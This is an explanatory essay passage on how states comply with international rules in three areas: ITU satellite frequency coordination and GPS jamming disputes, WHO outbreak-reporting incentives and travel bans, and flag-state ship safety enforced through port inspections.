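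The next step for a satellite is coordination. The government sends its plans to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent radio staff, which publishes them. The government then negotiates with the governments whose registered satellites the new one might affect. According to Jakhu, a state that registered first has no legal duty to make room for a newcomer. If neither the talks nor the Bureau's non-binding advice resolves the matter, the newcomer must wait six months before submitting its formal notice. Publication can also cause delays. In early 2026 the Bureau needed 14 months to publish a coordination request, although the rules allow only four.

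In the formal notice, the government tells the Bureau which frequency it has assigned to which station. The government must send a notice whenever the station could cause harmful interference abroad. The Bureau checks the notice against the rules and, if it conforms, records the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register with a right to international recognition. Other governments must then take the assignment into account when they choose frequencies for their own stations. The Bureau can also record an assignment that breaks the rules, but only for information.

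A satellite operator also has to use the frequencies its government has registered. Britain had until 17 December 2025 to bring one set of satellite frequencies back into use, but the satellite intended for them failed in August 2023, six months after its launch. In November 2025 Britain conceded that it would miss the deadline, and the Bureau deleted the entry in January 2026. Britain asked in March 2026 for an extension to September 2027. The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve part-time members who hear disputes, refused to consider the request because the entry no longer existed and other countries might already have made plans assuming the frequencies were free.

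Registration matters most when interference occurs. Under the treaty, interference with navigation and other safety services is harmful if it endangers their functioning. Interference with other services is harmful only if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts them while they are operating within the Regulations. Tenhula and Frank trace the first version of this definition to 1947 and note that critics still call it vague because it contains no measurable threshold.

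A government whose station suffers harmful interference fills in a standard form and sends it to the government responsible for the other transmitter. ITU's *Harmful Interference / Infringement* tells members to try direct contact first, between the operators if practicable. If that fails, the government can ask the Bureau for help. The Bureau looks first at the status of the two assignments, then at the technical causes, and sends both governments a recommendation. If the case remains unsolved, it goes to the Board, which can issue further recommendations.

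A complaint is often enough to stop interference. In early 2026 France complained that pirates were sending their own transmissions through gaps in the traffic on a French satellite. French engineers traced the source to Iraq. The Iraqi government never answered France's letters, but it acted, and the interference stopped on 27 February. Iraq had no stake in the pirates' activity and presumably lost little by stopping them.

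### What the ITU can do to a violator

The ITU's main power is over the Register, where it can refuse to recognize an assignment that doesn't conform and delete one that nobody uses. It has almost no power over a government that holds valid entries and breaks the rules anyway. Jakhu found no mechanism for sanctions, and the treaty offers arbitration, but no state had used it by 2010.

Iran has tested these limits since March 2023 with a complaint about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which works inside Iran without the government's permission. Norway registered the frequencies, and the United States has since registered some as well. The Board found Norway in breach of its obligations because Starlink can locate terminals and switch them off. Iran asked the Board to suspend the service's frequencies. According to the ITU minutes, the Board replied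 that it had no authority to do so, and one member said the Board had exhausted its tools and had no mandate to enforce anything. The United States answered that the Board had already gone too far.

According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the ITU's constitution allows it to deny new frequency rights to a violator. If so, the Board has been reluctant to use this power, since none of its decisions on Russian jamming between March 2025 and March 2026 mentions it. The Board can publish a case on the ITU's website and refer it to the next world radio conference. Jakhu warned that governments at these conferences decide mainly on wider political grounds.

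The Starlink dispute is about permission to provide a service, not interference between signals. Starlink works equally well without Iran's consent, so ignoring the Board does not degrade radio service for Norway or the United States.

### Who gets which share

Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that students of cooperation had paid too much attention to cheating and poor information, and too little to power. In global communications, he thought, states could usually see the benefit of a common arrangement. They disagreed about which one to choose, because each favoured different states. Suppose that two countries need a frequency band each. The good band is worth 3 to whoever gets it and the poor band is worth 1. Plan 1 gives A the good band, plan 2 gives it to B, and if both use the same band neither gets anything:

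| | B follows plan 1 | B follows plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A follows plan 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A follows plan 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Either plan would be stable, as with the rival radio phrases. But better information doesn't help the countries choose between them, because both countries already know what they stand to gain or lose.

Krasner described three ways power settles such a fight. A strong state may keep others from taking part. It may move first. If A has already built its transmitters for the good band, B can only choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. It may also change the payoffs with threats or rewards from another field. The ITU's "first-come, first-served" practice turns moving first into a procedure and has favoured countries that could launch satellites early.

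His cases were broadcasting, satellite photography of the earth, the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. No general regime developed for the first two, because the stronger side could do what it wanted alone. The United States could photograph a country without its consent. Western stations broadcast into the Soviet bloc, whose governments jammed them, and what people heard depended on who had the better equipment. In the radio spectrum and telecommunications, even strong states needed some cooperation, so developing countries could use their votes and their control over their own territory to win some concessions. One was a plan from the 1980s that reserves satellite positions in certain bands for every country, whether or not it is ready to use them.

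Krasner explains the terms of an agreement better than he explains compliance with it. In the table, B keeps to plan 1 despite resenting it. But if the poor band becomes too crowded to be worth anything, B loses nothing by transmitting on A's band, as Stein had noticed about countries without a usable frequency. Krasner's broadcasting case goes further, because a government that jams a foreign station wants to prevent reception and so gains from the outcome scored as zero for both sides in the table.

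Such a government may also have a reason to hide its actions. Britain says interference with the BBC's short-wave broadcasts comes from China, while China says its own monitoring detected only the BBC. The two countries did not listen at the same times, and interference can be intermittent. To settle the matter, the ITU would need at least three monitoring stations, preferably in different regions, to listen simultaneously for three weeks. A campaign in 2021 identified interference on about 70 per cent of the frequencies it monitored. Stein's view that secretly violating a coordination rule is pointless applies only to violators who want to communicate.

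### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is unusually easy to disrupt. GPS, the American system, uses satellites about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground with roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. A modest transmitter can drown out these signals with noise (jamming). A more sophisticated one can imitate them so that a receiver calculates a false position or time (spoofing). Because a navigation receiver cannot transmit, its owner cannot use it to interfere with the jammer in return.

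Many drones and missiles steer by radio navigation signals, so a country under attack may want to jam them. Suppose clear signals are worth 2 to each of two neighbouring countries, and stopping drones is worth 5 to the one at war. If that country jams the signals, it loses 2 and gains 5, for a net gain of 3. Its neighbour also loses 2 and can do nothing with its own radios to restore the signals.

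Airlines are reporting more of this interference. *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* (Ssenono) summarises a safety report by the airline association IATA in which reported jamming events rose by 67 per cent and spoofing incidents by 193 per cent. The summary gives no base period for these increases, though its other yearly comparisons are with 2024. Part of the rise may come from crews reporting a larger share of the incidents they see. Some interference comes from orbit. *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes how researchers in Texas and at Stanford identified the satellites behind one powerful source.

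The Regulations forbid both practices by banning superfluous, false and misleading signals. They also require a government to act immediately when it learns of harmful interference with frequencies used for flight safety. The Board has applied these rules to two governments, with very different results.

Jordan complained in 2024 of interference from west of its border, and Egypt later complained too. In March 2025 Israel said it had found no source matching the complaints. The Bureau brought the three governments together that July, and Israel committed to transmitting only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, for at most 15 minutes at a time. No further complaints had come in by November, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. Israel gave up little in the settlement, because it kept the right to jam when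 it mattered most. Its brief war with Iran had also ended in June, which may have reduced its need to jam.

The complaints against Russia have not stopped the interference. In June 2024 the Board urged it to stop any deliberate interference with other countries' satellites, after European operators reported months of disruption, including interrupted broadcasts. In March 2025 the Board took up interference with satellite navigation in the Baltic region, which measurements had traced to Russian territory. In July it found that Russia was causing this interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and added that a war between two countries did not excuse them from their obligations to others. By March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reporting daily interference that had spread from high altitudes to ground level and increasingly affected mobile phone networks.

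Russia explained itself at an online meeting with Lithuania that month. It denied intending to disrupt its neighbours but said it had to protect nuclear power stations and other sites from threats guided by satellite navigation. It also invoked an article of the ITU constitution on military radio installations. Lithuania replied that the article does not release a state from the duty to prevent harmful interference. Russia said that another authority decided the signals' strength and duration, and that ministries would need three to six months to discuss improvements. Those six months ended in September. In early November, RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reported that jamming in eastern Europe had increased and perhaps become more comprehensive (*GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank in one day*, 2026).

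Russia's neighbours have tried other ways to put pressure on it. In January 2026 the Baltic and North Sea states and Iceland promised stricter enforcement of maritime law, according to RNTF's *GNSS Disruption “the Last Straw” for Baltic and North Sea Countries* (2026). RNTF hoped this might persuade Russia to jam less. In March, eleven governments, supported by another twenty, sent the ITU a joint complaint, according to the title of ITU's *Submission from the Administrations of Estonia, Finland, France, Latvia, Lithuania* (2026).

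In November Russia ran for a seat on the Radio Regulations Board and lost with 58 votes, while the winners from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan received 111 and 70. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) links the defeat to Russia's isolation over the war in Ukraine, so the vote is weak evidence that states punish jamming itself.

Russia still uses the coordination system that it is breaking. In April 2026 the ITU posted Russia's complaint about interference with its satellites, *Submission by the Administration of the Russian Federation regarding harmful interference* (2026). A coordination standard holds only while the parties want the shared system to work, and a state can want that for one service and not for another. Russia wants clear links to its communication satellites, but it prefers that nobody, apparently including its own citizens, can navigate by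 satellite near the sites it is defending. Measurements from February 2025 in the files of Estonia's communications regulator, Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, show interference from Russia's Leningrad region on the GPS frequency and also around 1,602 MHz, the frequency of Russia's own navigation system, GLONASS.

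## Disease reporting: when honesty costs the state that reports

A new disease in a remote district is easier to hide than a jammer, which engineers in neighbouring countries can trace without the host government's help. At first, only local doctors and their health ministry may know about the disease, so the international rules on outbreaks rely on governments to report their own outbreaks.

The International Health Regulations took their present form in 2005 and came into force in 2007. The older version required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The present one covers any event that could become an international emergency. It binds every WHO member that does not opt out (Resolve to Save Lives, *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States*, 2026).

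### Three duties that depend on each other

A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report from its own health services. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, Article 6 requires the government to notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The fourth question makes the prospect of losing trade a reason to report, although it is most governments' main reason to stay silent.

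Article 5 requires each state to build the laboratories, train the staff and set up the reporting lines it needs to notice an outbreak.

Article 43 of WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) limits what other countries may do in response. A state may go further than WHO recommends only if it has scientific grounds and no reasonably available alternative would protect people equally well while restricting traffic less. If it turns travellers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (Taylor and Yamin, 2020) treats measures that go beyond WHO's recommendations as a legitimate use of sovereignty within these limits. The limits leave a lot of room for argument in the first weeks of a new disease, when there is little evidence for judging a travel ban.

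If states obeyed Article 43, a country would lose much less by reporting an outbreak. But Article 43 is itself a costly safety standard. A minister who keeps the border open takes the blame if an infected traveller arrives, while every country shares the benefit, which is that some other government may report more honestly next time. Governments often close their markets to countries that have just obeyed the disease-reporting rules, whereas in aviation they close them to countries that neglect the safety rules.

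### A reporting decision in numbers

Suppose a government discovers an outbreak. Reporting it will cost 100 in lost trade and bring 20 in foreign help, a net loss of 80. Concealing it costs nothing unless somebody exposes the outbreak, in which case the government loses the same 100 in trade and another 40 because other countries no longer trust it, a total of 140. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, concealment has an expected loss of 0.5 × 140 = 70, so the government conceals. At 60 per cent the expected loss is 84, so it reports. The two choices are equally bad when the chance of exposure is 80 ÷ 140, or about 57 per cent.

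Several changes would lower that break-even point:

| Situation | Net loss from reporting | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure above which reporting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 80 | 140 | 57% |
| Extra loss for concealment rises from 40 to 100 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Foreign help rises from 20 to 60 | 40 | 140 | 29% |
| Other states halve the trade loss for everyone | 30 | 90 | 33% |
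| Other states halve it only for countries that report | 30 | 140 | 21% |

Restraint by trading partners has the largest effect in this example, provided they show it only to countries that report. A government that learns of a serious AI incident could face a similar calculation when deciding whether to report it.

The example treats the trade loss as fixed. In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) let the loss depend on what trading partners learn from the report. They modelled the decision to report as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others draw conclusions from its actions. The government has imperfect evidence of an outbreak, and its trading partners decide on sanctions after seeing whether it reports.

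They find that some sanctions encourage reporting. If partners suspect hidden outbreaks and restrict trade with silent countries too, a government gains less by staying silent. Suppose a silent country loses 30 from these restrictions even if no outbreak is exposed. At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, a government that conceals an outbreak can then expect to lose 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 30 = 85, so it reports. But countries with nothing to hide also lose the 30.

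Better detection technology may not lead states to report more outbreaks. A more reliable test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners may respond to it with harsher sanctions.

Penalties for concealment can also weaken surveillance, because a government that never detects an outbreak can't be punished for hiding it. In the earlier 60 per cent case, a government that knows of the outbreak loses 80 by reporting it and expects to lose 84 by hiding it. If it had never tested anyone, it would lose the 100 in trade on exposure but not the 40 for dishonesty, so its expected loss would be 60. Doubling the penalty to 80 raises the expected loss from concealment to 108 but leaves the loss from ignorance at 60. In this example, a government will pay for testing only if the lives and money that early detection saves at home are worth more to it than 20 plus the cost of the laboratories.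 Aid can have a similar effect. One Health Trust (2011), in a summary of the two economists' work, warned that subsidies conditional on reporting give countries a further reason to cut back their own surveillance.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined which African countries reported meningitis to WHO over several decades. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Reporting then fell, especially among countries that had earlier reported relatively few cases. In 1996 an international scheme began to supply vaccine to countries with outbreaks, and more of the countries that had not reported before did so. This increase is harder to interpret than the earlier fall, because Africa also had a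 huge meningitis epidemic in 1996, and some countries may have had more cases to report.

### What reporting and silence have cost

Cholera broke out on the coast of Peru in January 1991. Other countries stopped buying Peruvian seafood and tourists stayed away, at a cost usually put at about $770 million. In September 1994 India announced an outbreak of plague in the city of Surat. It killed fewer than 60 people, but airlines cancelled flights, some governments blocked Indian goods, and the common estimate of India's losses is close to $2 billion. WHO had not recommended any of these restrictions. The totals don't separate the effect of official bans from that of fear. Many tourists would have cancelled anyway, so only part of the losses would have been avoided if governments had imposed no restrictions.

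China did not tell WHO about SARS for about three months. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) reports that health officials in Guangdong province informed the ministry in Beijing of an unusual pneumonia in November 2002. WHO received its first official account on 11 February 2003, a day after it picked up rumours from other sources. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus to other countries. SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed about 800. The Asian Development Bank estimated the loss to East and South-East Asian economies at about $18 billion. In April a retired army surgeon revealed that Beijing hospitals had many more cases than the government admitted, and China dismissed its health minister and the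 capital's mayor. China had not broken the Regulations, because SARS was not on the old list of three diseases. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, published in Resources, attributes the limited damage more to the virus's biology than to Chinese cooperation, since a more contagious virus could have done far more harm.

The new Regulations applied when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia, and WHO learned of it from the internet. WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January. The Regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply, and China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. Chinese officials did not confirm human-to-human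 spread until 20 January.

In both epidemics, treating the state as a single decision-maker leaves out the incentives of local officials. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. An outbreak can end a local official's career, while the losses from delay fall on the whole country and the rest of the world. Officials may therefore hide an outbreak from their own capital, and foreign governments' promises about trade will do little to change that.

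South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, as the Regulations require. Britain announced a flight ban the next day, and dozens of countries followed within a week. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. The country's tourism businesses said they lost about 1 billion rand (some $60 million) in bookings within days. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe.

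### The Ebola bans of 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO heard of unexplained deaths, some of them among health workers, in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* (2026), laboratory tests on 15 May identified Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola disease, and Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks the same day. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO thanked both governments for their frankness and advised all other countries not to restrict travel or trade, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored border crossings.

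The United States closed its border to most foreigners coming from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on 18 May, a day after the declaration. By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some kind of restriction (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). South Sudan had had no cases. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a country has less reason to stay silent about an outbreak if its neighbours would treat silence as suspicious, but South Sudan apparently had nothing to report and lost access anyway.

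Uganda had 19 confirmed Ebola cases by early June. Its health ministry traced 14 to people who had come from Congo or their carers, and said it had found no spread in the wider community. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) lists Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan, the Bahamas and Taiwan among the governments that had barred Ugandan travellers. The head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked them to reconsider because Uganda was reporting openly. The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reports that he had warned in May that bans could discourage transparency. But Uganda had itself suspended direct flights, buses and boats to and from Congo.

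Uganda's outbreak ended in August. Two months later, the United States and Canada were still restricting travellers linked to the country, according to The Independent Uganda's *Ebola or Politics?* (2026). The epidemic continued in Congo, which had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Both governments reported even though they could expect such bans. This is consistent with the costs and benefits of reporting, because an outbreak that kills nurses and sends patients to hospitals in a foreign capital is very hard to hide, and Congo badly needed outside help. A small outbreak that might die out before anyone abroad notices it is a harder test of whether a government will report.

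### Which states close their borders

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, dozens of states put up barriers in breach of the Regulations. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop attributed this to domestic politics. She argued that leaders who answer to voters but lack a strong health system have the most reason to close a border, because it is a quick and visible way to show that they are protecting people. In later work on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, she argued that WHO's declaration of an emergency had itself led states to put up barriers. The American order of May 2026, issued the day after that year's declaration, is consistent with her argument.

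The list of countries in 2026 fits her explanation of 2009 less well, because the United States and Canada have strong health systems and several of the Gulf and Middle Eastern states on the list are not democracies. European governments mostly did not impose bans. *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) found that they had largely converged on monitoring people according to their exposure and rapidly isolating suspected cases, instead of routine screening at the border. This approach is roughly what Article 43 calls for, and it shows that a worried government has alternatives to a ban.

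WHO's advice against travel bans isn't always right. Strict border closures helped Australia and New Zealand keep COVID-19 largely out until most of their people were vaccinated. A government that remembers this will not readily accept that travel restrictions never work. The case against them is much stronger for Ebola, which spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill.

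### Raising the chance of exposure

WHO can't fine a government for concealment, but it can make concealment less likely to succeed. Under the old rules it depended on official notifications. Since 2007 it may act on reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors' e-mail lists and software that searches the web for signs of disease. It must first ask the government to verify a report. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. States must also report cases they find in travellers from abroad, so neighbours may expose a country that exports a disease.

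Malani and Laxminarayan considered such informal surveillance an important channel. It comes from outside the government, so it is less likely than better official testing to discourage disclosure. In the example above, if rumours raise the chance of exposure from 50 to 60 per cent, the government reports without any new penalty or aid.

News of outbreaks travels faster than it used to. Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) studied outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The 2005 Regulations don't account for all of this improvement, because it began before they applied and the internet spread over the same years. The sample also leaves out any outbreak that a government successfully hid.

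Worsnop later used data on reporting times from 1996 to 2014 to examine whether states reported late because their laboratories were weak or because they were unwilling to report. She found that unwillingness contributed to the delays, and concluded that building laboratories would not be enough by itself.

### Laboratories that governments promised to build

Weak surveillance can delay a report even when a government is honest. In 2026, Ebola spread undetected for several weeks before the declaration, in a region with armed conflict and heavy cross-border movement. Congo's health minister, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), acknowledged that the initial response had been inadequate.

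The Regulations gave states five years to build their core capacities, which include surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. By the deadline in June 2012, only 42 states said they had them. WHO gave most of the others an extension to 2014, and by then the number had risen to 64. It then granted a final extension to 2016, but many states missed that deadline too.

Governments now grade themselves every year, and the world average has stayed at around 65 per cent since 2021. This is close to the average in ICAO's aviation audits, but here the ministries responsible score their own work. Since 2016 outside experts have also evaluated countries, but only by invitation. Countries don't lose market access for a low score. A low score might help a poor country attract aid, while a rich country has some reason to score itself too highly.

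Part of the shortfall comes from a lack of money. When a poor country pays for a laboratory, every other country gets earlier warning of outbreaks, but that country has to pay the staff itself. Some governments would therefore fail to meet this duty even if nobody punished them for reporting.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments negotiated changes to the Regulations and a separate treaty. The 2024 amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not reach in May, and they oblige WHO to help countries get medicines and vaccines in an emergency. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to help poorer countries find money for their core capacities, though the mechanism has no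 large fund of its own.

These changes mainly affect the 20 that a reporting country receives in the example and do little about the 100 that it loses. Under the amended Article 43, a country harmed by another's travel ban can ask WHO's Director-General to help with consultations, which stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. The country that imposed the ban does not have to lift it.

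A new committee of member states held its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026 to oversee how states carry out the Regulations. In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) report that the committee's draft terms of reference describe its work as collaboration and peer learning, and they object that the draft would give member states too little control over WHO's staff. Such a committee may help a government that lacks skills, but it has no means of penalizing a country that imposes a ban.

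The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, could increase the reward for openness. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need. A country that reported late could therefore receive as much as one that reported at once, which is fair to its population but gives its government little extra reason to report promptly. The reserved supplies would also not help in the most common case, an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic.

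None of this applies yet, because states can't join the agreement until they have settled an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. States missed their first target for settling the annex, the Assembly of May 2026. In September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, and which pathogens the system should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

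The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. In October, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that the United States objected to the references to the Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement, among other things. For a country deciding whether to report an outbreak, the American position matters more than most of the 153 votes in favour, because losing access to the American market or losing American visitors can account for a large part of what it loses by reporting.

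## Ship safety: countries that earn fees from the ships they must police

Enforcing ship safety rules can reduce a government's income more directly than reporting an outbreak, which puts its trade at risk. Shipowners pay the government registration fees, and if its inspectors demand too much, owners can move their ships to another country's register. The harm from a badly kept ship falls mostly on its crew and on any coast it hits, often thousands of miles from the country that certified it.

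### What a flag state must do

A merchant ship gets its nationality by joining a country's register and flying that country's flag. That country, called the flag state, has almost sole authority over the ship on the high seas. After a collision there, for example, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets only the flag state order the ship detained.

In return, Article 94 of the convention requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards. Article 217 also requires the flag state to inspect its ships periodically to check that their certificates match their actual condition. Both articles appear in *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A government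 that sees a flag state neglecting these duties may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. The convention sets no penalty for a flag state that does nothing.

Most of the technical rules are in the SOLAS convention. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, governments adopted the first version in 1914 in response to the Titanic disaster. The current version covers watertight compartments, fire protection, lifeboats, radios and how companies manage safety. The flag state must ensure that its ships comply, and certificates on board serve as proof.

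Shipping has coordination standards too, such as the rule that two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. Other standards are costly to follow, such as the duty to maintain fire doors, because the owner pays for the work every year and may never need the doors.

### Competition between registers

The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one, and a 1986 treaty that tried to define it never came into force. This leaves countries free to run open registries, which accept ships whose owners live elsewhere, and many do. Panama's grew from the 1920s, when some American owners wanted to escape Prohibition and American labour rules. Liberia followed in the late 1940s with a registry that Americans designed and a company in Virginia now runs.

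At the start of 2026 the world's merchant fleet could carry 2.5 billion tons. Liberia had 447 million tons of this capacity on its register, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, the three had about 45 per cent of the total. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, 397 million tons, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

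An invented example shows why a register might neglect its duties. Suppose a worn-out tanker has a 1 per cent chance each year of a wreck that would do $200 million of damage. Repairs costing $500,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent, preventing $1.6 million of expected damage a year. But a wreck costs the owner little if the ship belongs to a company with no other assets. The register earns perhaps $50,000 a year in fees from the ship. If it insists on the repairs, the owner moves to a less demanding flag, the register loses the fees, and the coasts are no safer.

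If every register enforced the safety rules, shipowners could not avoid them by switching registers, and no register would lose fees to a more lenient one. But any one register could win customers by being lenient, so the registers face a prisoner's dilemma, at least if they care only about fees. Many governments also care about their reputation and about seafarers.

### Surveyors whom the shipowner pays

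The Marshall Islands has roughly 40,000 inhabitants and could not staff the world's ports with its own surveyors. The treaties allow flag states to delegate surveys, and most delegate them to classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for hulls and machinery and check whether ships meet them. The earliest began in eighteenth-century London to tell insurers which ships were sound.

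Today shipowners choose and pay the classification society that surveys their ships, even when it does so on the flag state's behalf. A society whose surveyor demands expensive steelwork may lose the customer, so it has the same reason to be lenient as the register. The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker, changed societies in 1998, the year before it broke up off Brittany. French courts later convicted the new society, Italy's RINA, over the oil spill.

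Classification societies also have reasons to be strict. Insurers and charterers distrust a careless society, and the leading societies have agreed not to take over a ship until its owner completes the overdue repairs that the previous society required. The Paris MoU, Europe's port inspection agreement, includes a performance table for societies alongside the one for flags in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). ClassNK, a Japanese society, analyses the detentions of ships it has surveyed. There were 425 such detentions in 2025, according to IIMS's *Fire safety and ageing ships signal PSC compliance pressure* (2026).

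The flag state remains responsible for what its classification societies do. A Council of the EU text on flag-state duties calls for "strict and thorough monitoring" of them and for maritime administrations to have enough technical expertise of their own. A government that has delegated all its surveys may no longer employ anyone who can tell whether they were done well.

### Inspection in port

A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and in a foreign port it comes under another government's authority. The Law of the Sea Convention lets a country enforce its conditions for entering port, and SOLAS lets the country's inspectors inspect the ship itself if they have clear grounds to doubt its certificates. Port state control is the practice of inspecting foreign ships and, if necessary, detaining them until the owner fixes dangerous faults.

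Port states have better incentives than flag states. A wreck near the port would pollute their own coast, and being strict with foreign ships does not hurt their own shipowners. Governments that banned unsafe foreign airlines had similar incentives. But a strict port can lose business to a more lenient one nearby, so neighbouring countries gain by acting together. In 1982, fourteen European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which they share records and follow common inspection rules. Canada joined later, and other regions have copied the arrangement.

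The Paris system gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age and inspection record, and on the records of its flag state, classification society and operating company. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship may go two to three years without one. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious faults, and a ship detained repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region.

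The system also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags. It counts inspections and detentions over three years for every flag with at least 30 inspections, according to the Paris MoU (2026). The traditional formula starts from a detention rate of 7 per cent and leaves a margin for luck. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limits are:

black list: more than 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*) detentions

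white list: fewer than 0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*) detentions

For a flag with 200 inspections, 7 per cent would mean 14 detentions. The formula puts the flag on the black list if it has 21 or more detentions, on the white list if it has 7 or fewer, and on the grey list otherwise.

The lists can reduce what a register gains by leniency. A register that accepts one bad ship earns one more fee, but the extra detentions can push its flag down a list. All its other customers then face more inspections, and owners of good ships may leave. Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026) describes a report on the detentions of Cypriot-flagged ships. The report stresses that the flag is on the white lists of both the Paris agreement and its Asia-Pacific counterpart, and it urges owners to fix common faults to improve the flag's record further.

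Detention makes neglect expensive for the single owner. Suppose the worn-out tanker is inspected twice a year, and each inspection has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a detention that costs $600,000 in delays and lost business. Neglect then costs an expected $600,000 a year, more than the $500,000 for repairs, so the owner repairs the ship.

Inspectors under the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). They found faults in 9,879 (60 per cent), detained 688 ships and banned 19. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024 but slightly below the 4.25 per cent of 2022. Fire safety was the largest category of faults, at 16.8 per cent, and fire doors alone accounted for 3.1 per cent, according to the Paris MoU. The detention rate doesn't measure the condition of the world fleet,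 because inspectors choose risky ships more often.

### Did the flags improve?

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre asked why open registries had not all sunk to the lowest standard available. She found that many had raised their standards, though not to the level of the traditional maritime countries. She attributed this to exclusion, in which states and other groups offered something valuable, such as quick passage through a port, only to ships that met their conditions. Registries that wanted to attract shipowners who needed these benefits had to improve, while others specialized in owners who did not need them.

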